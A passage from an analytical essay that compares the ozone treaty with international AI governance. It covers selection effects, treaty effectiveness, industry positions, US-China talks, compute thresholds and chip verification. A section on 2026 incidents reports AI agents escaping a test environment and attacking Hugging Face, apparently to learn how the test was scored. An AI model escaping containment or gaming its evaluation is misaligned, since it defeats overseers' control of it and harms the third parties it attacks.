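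They explicitly set political feasibility aside, so they made no forecast. The treaty would have been more useful to them as a source of designs. They wanted members to restrict exports of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, much as the treaty restricted trade in CFCs, but they did not cite it for this idea. They also wanted members to share the benefits of the laboratory's research so that poorer countries had a reason to join, again without citing the treaty.

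### The objection on the forums

The claim that ozone was too easy to be a useful precedent recurs in online discussions of AI risk. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects posts by safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company. One post gives their opinions on a list of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, including the argument that people cannot cooperate to avoid building AGI. A reader commented that maybe they can, and told the ozone story in almost the same words as a July 2022 tweet by Derek Thompson, a writer at *The Atlantic*. In the tweet, which LADbible reported, Thompson called the treaty perhaps the greatest example of global cooperation in history.

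The same reader counted about 15 years from the discovery of the problem to the treaty (13, counting from the 1974 paper) and worried that scientists might have to persuade the world about AI in much less time. Someone else replied that the example was misleading because CFCs never played a major role in the economy and were easy to replace. This person added that climate change had received far more attention than AGI, and scientists still had not persuaded the world to cooperate on it.

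A similar exchange followed in September 2024, after Tom Dlal marked the treaty's 37th anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum by calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A commenter replied that people misread the treaty as an encouraging precedent for climate change, AI and biosecurity. The commenter called it "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was concentrated, there were very few factories and substitution was easy.

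Other participants made three replies. The first was that the treaty still required a joint decision. The second was that AI was also concentrated, with a handful of leading laboratories in a single country, so governments could pause them fairly easily for a while. The person who wrote this was not recommending a pause or claiming that it would make AI safe. The third, more general reply was that people underrate what they can do about big problems when the political will exists.

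The reply about concentration is only a partial answer. AI may share concentration, one of the four favourable features, but the American proposal of 1980 failed even though there were just as few CFC producers then.

The reply about political will risks being circular. People usually infer that the will existed from the fact that governments acted, and will inferred that way can't explain why they acted. The reply is more useful as a warning against treating a government's current position as permanent. In 1981 an observer could reasonably have concluded that the Reagan administration would never support strong limits on CFCs, but six years later its negotiators were demanding them.

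In another discussion, participants considered whether a public statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war should also have mentioned ozone loss. One argued against it because the comparison would suggest that AI was trivially easy to deal with. Another thought people should judge a risk by the harm it would do if nobody intervened, however easy the intervention proved to be. Both have a point, because the size of a danger and the difficulty of removing it are separate questions. Ozone loss was a very large danger by the EPA's forecasts, even though it was cheap to prevent.

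Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026), an article on an American environmental-law blog, rejects the objection. It calls the belief that substitutes were ready before the key decisions "almost entirely wrong" and credits the threat of deep cuts with producing them. That is fair for refrigeration and much of electronics, but overstated for spray cans. It also does not rule out that CFCs were easier to replace than most things would be under the same threat. Jehn's *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* combines the two views, calling the treaty a stunning success on a relatively straightforward problem.

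### How much one success should change a forecast

Even if the ozone problem had been no easier than most, citing the treaty would still involve a selection effect. People who want an encouraging example look for a success, so finding one is hardly surprising.

Suppose that attempts to control dangerous technologies succeed either 50 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which. Someone draws one past attempt at random and finds that it succeeded. This result is five times as likely if the true rate is 50 per cent, so a person who had thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 83 per cent confident in the higher one.

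Now suppose the person looks through ten past attempts and reports only that at least one succeeded. If p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten attempts, that chance is 99.9 per cent at the higher rate and 65 per cent at the lower one. Such a report is only about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it would raise someone's confidence in the higher rate from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent.

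| What someone learns | Chance if the success rate is 50% | Chance if it is 10% | Odds for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, drawn at random, succeeded | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |
| At least one of two attempts succeeded | 75% | 19% | 3.9 to 1 |
| At least one of ten succeeded | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 to 1 |
| At least one of thirty succeeded | Nearly 100% | 96% | 1.04 to 1 |
| Exactly one of ten succeeded | 1% | 39% | 1 to 40 |

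The selection effect therefore depends on how many cases someone could have chosen from. If the pool is all international environmental agreements, it is large, and one success shows very little. If it includes only attempts to phase out a profitable technology worldwide, it may be small, and the ozone treaty deserves more weight. People who cite the treaty rarely say which pool they have in mind.

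The last row is a problem for anyone who praises the treaty as the greatest example of global cooperation. Calling it unique makes a better story but also implies that the other attempts went worse. If ten attempts produced exactly one success, that is strong evidence for the lower rate, because a 50 per cent rate would normally have produced about five.

More examples do not help if people choose them in the same way. Besides ozone, Solomon's book *Solvable* covers smog, leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT, all problems on which governments made great progress. She told her hosts about the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required car makers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent before they knew how. Industry leaders said it was impossible, while a General Motors engineer privately told a Senate staff member that the company could build whatever the law required. The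 car makers met the requirement a little late. Her account is good evidence that a strict rule can lead companies to produce technology they say they do not have, but it does not show how often strict rules fail, since she was not looking for failures.

### Adding the difficulty of the problem

The random draw in the example was from attempts assumed to be equally hard. Suppose instead that attempts on easy problems succeed 90 per cent of the time, and that the unknown rate of 50 or 10 per cent applies only to hard problems. If AI is a hard problem, a forecast for it depends on the unknown rate. A success on a problem that was certainly easy is then no evidence about AI, because it was equally likely whichever rate is true.

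Nobody is certain how easy the ozone problem was. If q is the probability that it was easy, the odds in favour of the higher rate for hard problems, after one success drawn at random, are:

(0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)) ÷ (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))

| Probability that the ozone problem was easy | Odds for the higher rate on hard problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.1 to 1 |
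| 100% | 1 to 1 |

Even a fifty-fifty chance that the problem was easy removes most of the evidence, and the selection effect removes nearly all of the rest. If someone picks a success from ten attempts, each with an even chance of having been easy, the odds are about 1.001 to 1.

These numbers depend on the invented rates, but the reasoning shows why the argument about substitutes matters so much for a forecast. If cheap substitutes were always easy to obtain, q is high and the precedent is nearly worthless for harder problems. If the treaty's limits produced them, q is lower and the success is better evidence of what rules can do. The evidence on electronics lowers q a little, and the evidence on spray cans raises it.

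Methyl bromide, HFCs and nitrous oxide are in some ways better evidence than CFCs for forecasting how an AI agreement would go. They drew attention because they did harm, before anyone knew how the treaty's members would handle them, so they are less subject to the selection effect. They suggest that progress would be slow and incomplete. However, members dealt with them through institutions already set up for CFCs, and an AI agreement would have to start without any.

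### How often treaties work

An obvious way to avoid the selection effect is to start with the record of treaties in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues attempted this on a large scale in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. The team then statistically combined the estimates from the 82 higher-quality studies.

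Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, while those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues also found that when treaties did have effects, they seemed to come from changes in norms and expectations rather than from longer-term legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature drafters could control that showed potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

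This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to manage AI by treaty, but the study estimated average effects, so the share of treaties that worked is still unknown. The 224 evaluations also cover a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and researchers presumably chose treaties with data they could analyse. Many such studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that stayed out. That comparison gets harder as more countries join, and every country has now joined the ozone treaty.

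Scholars do not completely agree about the ozone treaty. Young (2011), a review of what makes environmental agreements effective, notes that some people see evidence that countries cut CFCs voluntarily. Murdoch and Sandler made this argument, and Wagner later criticised their data. If a treaty this well regarded still has doubters, a researcher counting successes will face many judgement calls in less famous cases.

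Case studies give a somewhat better picture than the statistics. In *Environmental regime effectiveness*, Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002) compared 14 international arrangements by how hard each problem was and how well equipped the members were to solve it. They call a problem "malign" when what is best for each country conflicts with what is best for the group, and "benign" when there is little such conflict. They class four of the arrangements as effective: the ozone treaty, the agreement that ended dumping in the North Sea, the agreement that ended the sea dumping of low-level radioactive waste, and the management of Pacific tuna. Others, such as the agreement on cross-border air pollution in Europe, had mixed results. Overall, the arrangements did better than the researchers' theory predicted.

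Four out of 14 is about 29 per cent, but this is not a general success rate, because the researchers did not choose the cases at random. Their distinction between malign and benign problems is more useful, and it shows why a single label for ozone would be misleading. On the EPA's figures, the problem was benign for the United States, but it was malign for India until the Multilateral Fund changed the terms.

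### Restraint that leaves no trace

There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people probably underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. People see the inventions that spread, but those abandoned early leave little more than archives and cancelled budgets, so anyone who judges from memory will conclude that restraint almost never works.

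Suppose societies considered 40 dangerous technologies, went ahead with 20 and gave up the other 20. If people remember all the technologies that went ahead but only five of those given up, they will believe that restraint succeeded in five cases out of 25, or 20 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

The ozone treaty shows how a success can fade from memory. Thompson wrote his tweet in reply to Matt Walsh, an American conservative commentator, who had asked why nobody talked about the ozone layer any more and took the silence as a sign that the alarm had been false. After interviewing Solomon, the podcast hosts said they thought people had forgotten the story partly because it had no single hero. If people can forget a problem that was on the evening news for years, they can certainly forget programmes that ended before most of the public had heard of them.

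Counting such cases properly is difficult, because people abandon technologies for many reasons. In Project Plowshare, the American government set off 27 nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973 to test whether they could dig canals and harbours or release natural gas. It later shut the programme down, partly because the public opposed the fallout, but also because the gas was slightly radioactive and hard to sell. Plowshare counts as restraint only to the extent that somebody gave up something they still wanted. A technology that disappointed its own supporters is a poor comparison for AI, which companies and governments want very much.

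Maas's argument therefore does not cancel out the selection effect. A famous success makes cooperation look more common than it was, and forgotten cases of restraint make restraint look rarer than it was, but nobody knows the size of either error. To measure them, someone would have to list dangerous technologies without regard to how each one turned out, and separately judge how badly people wanted each one at the time.

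### Which claims survive

One success is enough to refute the claim that governments can never agree to give up a profitable technology, however the speaker chose it. But few serious pessimists about AI go that far. Many argue more narrowly that rival powers will not give up a technology they consider decisive for their wealth and security. CFCs were never that important to anyone, so the ozone case is not evidence against this argument.

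Claims about the treaty's design can also hold even if the case was chosen with bias, provided they rest on comparisons within the treaty's history. China and India stayed out before members agreed to the Multilateral Fund and joined soon afterwards. Air sampling detected illegal CFC-11 production that the reporting system had missed. These contrasts are evidence about the rules regardless of why the treaty was chosen. Hoffman and colleagues' finding on enforcement independently supports Barrett's emphasis on the trade measures, because it comes from many other agreements.

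One writer on AI and climate governance has proposed three lessons for AI. The first is to give tests of dangerous capabilities legal force, so that a company could not release a model that crossed a set threshold. The writer reasons that the ozone treaty worked because scientists gave governments specific, measurable indicators. That explanation fits the tightening after 1988 much better than the first cuts of 1987. The second lesson, to make it costly to leave or stay out of an agreement, has better support in the treaty's record. The third, to work through political networks that climate campaigners have already built, owes little to the ozone case.

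Legal Planet draws lessons for fossil fuels that are general enough to apply elsewhere: starting with a club of ambitious countries instead of waiting for everyone, limiting production directly, tightening the limits in stages, and allowing temporary exemptions under independent review. The methyl bromide exemptions are a warning about the last lesson.

Solomon likewise told her hosts that agreements have to start slowly. She described the original protocol as only a freeze on production, although it also required cuts. That modest start was acceptable because a few years of delay would slow the ozone layer's recovery but not prevent it. She suggested asking how hard a mistake with any technology would be to undo. If some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, starting with a weak agreement and improving it with experience would be much riskier than it was for CFCs.

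## AI compared with CFCs, feature by feature

AI partly shares two of the features that made CFCs easier to control. As of late 2026, a small number of companies build the most capable AI, and some of them have asked governments for limits. It is much less clear that AI has a safer substitute, or that anyone can measure the danger. AI also involves military competition and a pace of change that the ozone negotiators did not face.

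### Few producers, but easy copying

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are few. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, refers to twelve leading AI companies, about as many as the thirteen CFC makers that jointly tested substitutes. The leading group is smaller still. By May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all American, had each released a model scoring above 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

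Computing power is even more concentrated by country than CFC production was. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. In 1985, American factories made only about 30 per cent of the world's CFCs. The computing figures are rough because companies do not publish full counts of their chips.

The American government can therefore regulate much of the AI industry by itself, sometimes very quickly. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both.

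Copying makes AI much harder to control than CFCs. A company that wanted to compete with DuPont had to build a factory and keep buying raw materials. Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

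Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its findings, gives a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the general lag at about three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up, though they do not seem to be falling far behind either. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

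Companies that follow may need far less computing power than those that lead. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148.2, and GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and about eleven times as many, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the real ratio could be quite different.

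Rules for a dozen companies could work for models not yet trained, but they would do little about models already published. The hidden CFC workshops in China had to keep making the gas to stay in business, and each batch gave inspectors and air-monitoring stations another chance to detect it. A downloaded model keeps working without further production, and copying it costs almost nothing.

### What buyers could use instead

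Under the Montreal Protocol, a substitute had to do the same job with less harm. Open-weight AI models are good commercial substitutes, but they do not meet that standard. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the tasks that had brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. Such models give customers a second supplier, but they also give regulators another source of risk to control, much as a second CFC factory would.

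One reason to think superintelligence has safer substitutes is that customers mostly pay for things like working software and quick answers to routine questions, which don't obviously require AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence while leaving today's applications in use. Some narrow systems are also very valuable. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists and cannot be used to hack computers.

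The electronics industry's experience with CFC-113 offers some support for this case. Manufacturers found out how little they needed the solvent only when they expected to lose it. Companies that now buy the most capable AI model may likewise have had no reason to check whether a weaker one would do in a better-organised process.

The counterargument is that usefulness and danger are harder to separate in AI than in CFCs. Chemists could remove the chlorine from a refrigerant and keep the cooling, but a model needs largely the same skill to repair a security flaw as to exploit one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

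Autonomy raises the same difficulty. A system that works for hours without supervision saves its owner more labour than one that stops to ask, but it also has more time to do something nobody wanted. If customers will pay extra for autonomy, a less autonomous system will lose sales unless a rule also limits its competitors' autonomy.

Nobody knows how much of the demand for AI a deliberately limited system could meet. Experts in 1987 were similarly unsure how much of the demand for CFCs substitutes could meet, and some were too pessimistic. That is a reason to try limited systems, but with CFCs, chemists had at least already identified the harmful part of the product.

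### How much the companies could lose

CFCs accounted for 2 per cent of DuPont's sales and very little of its profit. AI models bring in nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position, because they earn most of their money from advertising, but both have made AI central to their plans.

A limit on training would be less drastic than a ban on CFCs in one respect, because a developer could keep selling its existing models. The developer would also save the cost of training the next one. Its main loss would be the growth that investors expect, which may be most of a young company's value.

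The four-month lag explains why a developer would not want to accept a limit alone. If it stopped training while others continued, customers could soon get an equally good model from a competitor. DuPont had the same worry about European producers. Losing those customers could threaten the survival of Anthropic or OpenAI, which was never at stake for DuPont.

### DuPont in 1986 or DuPont in 1988

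In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes it as a call for a global slowdown and quotes his warning that commercial incentives could produce "a race to the bottom". The Korea Times summarises his proposals as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a path to shared standards. A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

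OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the same month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later published an essay, on 22 November, that warned of humanity losing control and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

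The position of Anthropic and OpenAI looks most like DuPont's in 1986, when it called a worldwide limit on CFCs prudent but went on making them. Both AI companies want rules that would also bind their competitors. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, though it set no date. No frontier developer has made a comparable promise about its main product, and it would be surprising if one did, since none has a replacement to sell.

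AI companies describe a greater danger than DuPont did. DuPont saw no immediate danger from CFCs in 1986, whereas Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. DuPont's scientists also persuaded their managers privately, while AI researchers are making their argument in public.

AI companies face much less government pressure than CFC producers did. In 1986 DuPont expected strict American rules. In 2026 President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. Some members of Congress disagree with him, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. But a company that asks this administration for strict rules can be fairly confident that it will not have to obey them soon.

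A company's request for rules is therefore weaker evidence of its intentions than it was in 1986. Giving up sales is better evidence, and AI companies have done this to some extent. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of the model's hacking abilities, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security. Neither was a lasting limit, and a company might also delay a product to avoid blame for an accident.

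### Capability tests and escaped agents

AI researchers have many measurements, but most are of what a model can do. Some tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. METR, a non-profit that estimates the longest tasks AI models can complete, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On Epoch AI's furniture assembly test, the top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Once a model scores near the maximum, a test can measure little further progress.

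Harder tests would solve that problem, but they still wouldn't measure how much harm a given capability could do. By 1988 ozone scientists could tell governments roughly how much chlorine would keep the Antarctic hole open, but nobody can name the test score at which an AI model becomes a danger to the public. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, either.

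The incidents of 2026 are closer to observed damage. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and joined many other AI agents in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Common Dreams, the attack went on for days before Hugging Face itself raised the alarm. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other hacking incidents.

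These incidents could become AI's ozone hole, a clear warning that did limited damage. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". But the attack on Hugging Face has at least two possible explanations. The company running the agents may have contained them badly, or models may be becoming capable and persistent enough to defeat ordinary containment.

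The two explanations predict different things, as the three theories of the ozone hole did. If poor containment was the main cause, escapes should become rare once companies repair their test environments. If capability was the main cause, escapes should continue in new forms despite the repairs, and more capable models should escape more often under the same conditions. Researchers could test this last prediction by putting successive models in identical environments. The incidents are alarming, but without such results from several companies, researchers cannot tell how fast the danger is growing.

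A simple count of incidents would also be misleading. The count depends on how many agents companies run, how closely they watch them and how much they disclose, so a careful company could report more incidents than a careless one. The ozone treaty's self-reported production figures had a similar weakness.

According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but they don't share a benchmark. A model could cross one company's threshold and remain below another's.

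The most quoted numbers about AI risk are personal estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, so the two are not directly comparable. The EPA's forecast of skin cancers was also uncertain, but it came from a model that other scientists could run with different assumptions.

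The lack of an agreed measure for AI need not prevent a first agreement, since countries signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what was causing the ozone hole. The lack of a measure would matter more when members tried to tighten the limits.

### The United States and China

CFCs were a commercial matter. Armed forces used them to clean circuit boards, but no government thought that having more CFCs than its rival would help it win a war. Many officials in Washington and Beijing do think something like this about AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary.

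Each country has reason to fear slowing AI development alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. By contrast, when the United States cut its CFC use, it gained far more than it spent, whatever other countries did.

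In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models and keep human judgement in control.

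Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

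The closest ozone comparison is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which also set no limits but was a signed treaty with a plan to negotiate a protocol within two years. The AI dialogue has no such plan, though it includes the two countries whose consent matters most.

American domestic AI policy is also voluntary so far. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord may produce useful habits, but it does not threaten companies with anything worse if they fail. CFC users shared what they knew because they faced such a threat.

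Countries have limited weapons despite intense rivalry, so competition does not make agreement impossible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and expresses doubt that a broad AI agreement is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. If Washington and Beijing both come to fear losing control of AI, each will gain more from its own restraint, and the problem will look to them more like ozone did to the United States.

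### Months instead of years

CFCs accumulate slowly enough that the ozone treaty's members could wait up to four years between reviews of the limits. A four-year cycle would be too slow for AI. According to Epoch AI, a new frontier capability reaches open-weight models in about four months and consumer hardware within a year. A review four years after the capability first appeared would be at least three years too late to keep it off home computers.

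Some people expect far greater changes within that time. Coxon told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves. Forecasts like this could easily be wrong, and slower progress would give governments more time. But wrongly expecting slow progress would be worse than wrongly expecting fast progress, because negotiators might have nothing left to control, rather than just having negotiated too early.

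Speed may also help start negotiations. Washington and Beijing agreed on their dialogue within weeks of the September warnings, whereas CFC producers spent years asking for more research. But governments may not be able to move from talks to limits as quickly.

### Treaty rules proposed for AI

Several proposals for AI contain rules that closely resemble the ozone treaty's, although they more often cite nuclear agreements. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, combines regulation at home, wide sharing of AI's benefits and joint restrictions on supplying essential inputs to countries that stay out. These three parts correspond fairly well to the treaty's limits, Multilateral Fund and trade measures.

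Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed thresholds. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would not restrict smaller runs.

This is much stricter than the original Montreal Protocol, which began with a freeze. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 66 times the prohibited amount of compute, and Kimi K2.5 almost six times. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they suggest introducing the restrictions in stages.

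Computing power is also a less stable measure than ozone depletion potential. A kilogram of CFC-11 does the same harm whoever makes it, but better methods let developers get more capability each year from the same number of operations. Members of an AI treaty would have to keep lowering its computing threshold or restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research, which would be far more intrusive than anything in the ozone treaty.

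**Trade measures.** The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS (2026), which runs American export controls, issued a rule to stop restricted companies from using such chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if a data centre will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

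The ozone treaty's members faced a similar gap with goods made using CFCs, and gave up on closing it because testing the goods would have cost too much. The chip rule instead makes exporters and data centres check who their customers are. This may be easier, but it depends on honest records of who owns each customer.

The chip rule also differs from the ozone trade measures in its purpose. A country could escape the ozone trade bans by meeting the ozone limits, but China cannot escape the chip rule by accepting safety limits, so the rule gives it no reason to accept any. The rule does give China a reason to make its own chips, which would later weaken the American threat. The United States could change this by offering access to chips in return for verified limits, but the November rule contains no such offer.

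Trade measures could be very effective against most other countries. In the worked example for the London meeting, each member's trade mattered equally, so a threat needed the backing of several members. Computing capacity is much more concentrated. If an AI agreement cut outsiders off from its members' capacity, they would lose access to 75 per cent of the world's total with the United States as the only member, and 90 per cent if China joined too. Those two members could be enough to bring in nearly everyone else, as Scher and colleagues expect. Getting the two to join is difficult because no third country has comparable leverage over either.

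**Verification.** Air monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11 emissions without China's permission. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air. Outsiders can often find a large data centre because it uses so much electricity, but they cannot easily tell from its power use whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers.

Most proposals therefore rely on counting chips. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the few factories that make them and search for existing ones using company reports, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. Under their proposal, only monitored sites could hold more than 16 chips as powerful as the H100, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

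Simple arithmetic shows why they chose so small a number. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. Dividing each threshold by the combined speed of the hidden chips gives these training times:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 750 | 4 hours | 15 days |

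A hidden group of 16 chips could quickly pass the level of training that requires approval, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. With 750 chips, a cheater could reach it before most inspectors could arrange a visit. Better training methods would shorten the part of those two years in which detection would still be useful.

Inspections need a government's consent, which it can withdraw. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security agreements and found several failures of verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspections, and defectors exposed it. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Russia accepted American inspections under the New START treaty for years, then stopped allowing them.

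Companies may object too. The United States rejected one method of checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty partly because it might reveal trade secrets, and an AI developer's model is a far more valuable secret than a CFC factory's output. But Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. That seems plausible for a company that cooperates, but verification would be much harder if a government were hiding its own project.

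### The comparison in one table

The last column gives AI's position relative to CFCs in the late 1980s.

| Point | CFCs | AI in late 2026 | AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A handful of large companies and some small ones | About a dozen leading companies | Similar |
| Concentration by country | About 30 per cent of production in the United States | About 75 per cent of computing capacity in the United States | Easier |
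| Copying | Needs a factory and raw materials | Open-weight models follow in about four months | Harder |
| Substitutes | Uncertain in 1987, later found for most uses | Weaker or narrower systems might meet many needs | Unknown |
| Income at stake | 2 per cent of DuPont's sales | Nearly all revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI, less at Google and Meta | Harder |
| Industry position | DuPont for limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | Anthropic and OpenAI for rules, with no offer to stop | Similar to 1986 |
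| Threat of national regulation | EPA pressing for deep cuts | President opposed, some members of Congress in favour | Harder |
| Measuring the danger | Chlorine and ozone, in agreed units | Capability tests and incidents, with no agreed link to harm | Harder |
| Checking compliance | Factory records, later air sampling | Chip tracking and inspections that need consent | Harder |
| Trade pressure on outsiders | Needed many members | Two members might be enough, but not to move China or the United States | Easier for most countries |
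| Rivalry between major powers | Mainly commercial | Military and economic | Harder |
| Time available | Years between reviews | Months between important models | Harder |
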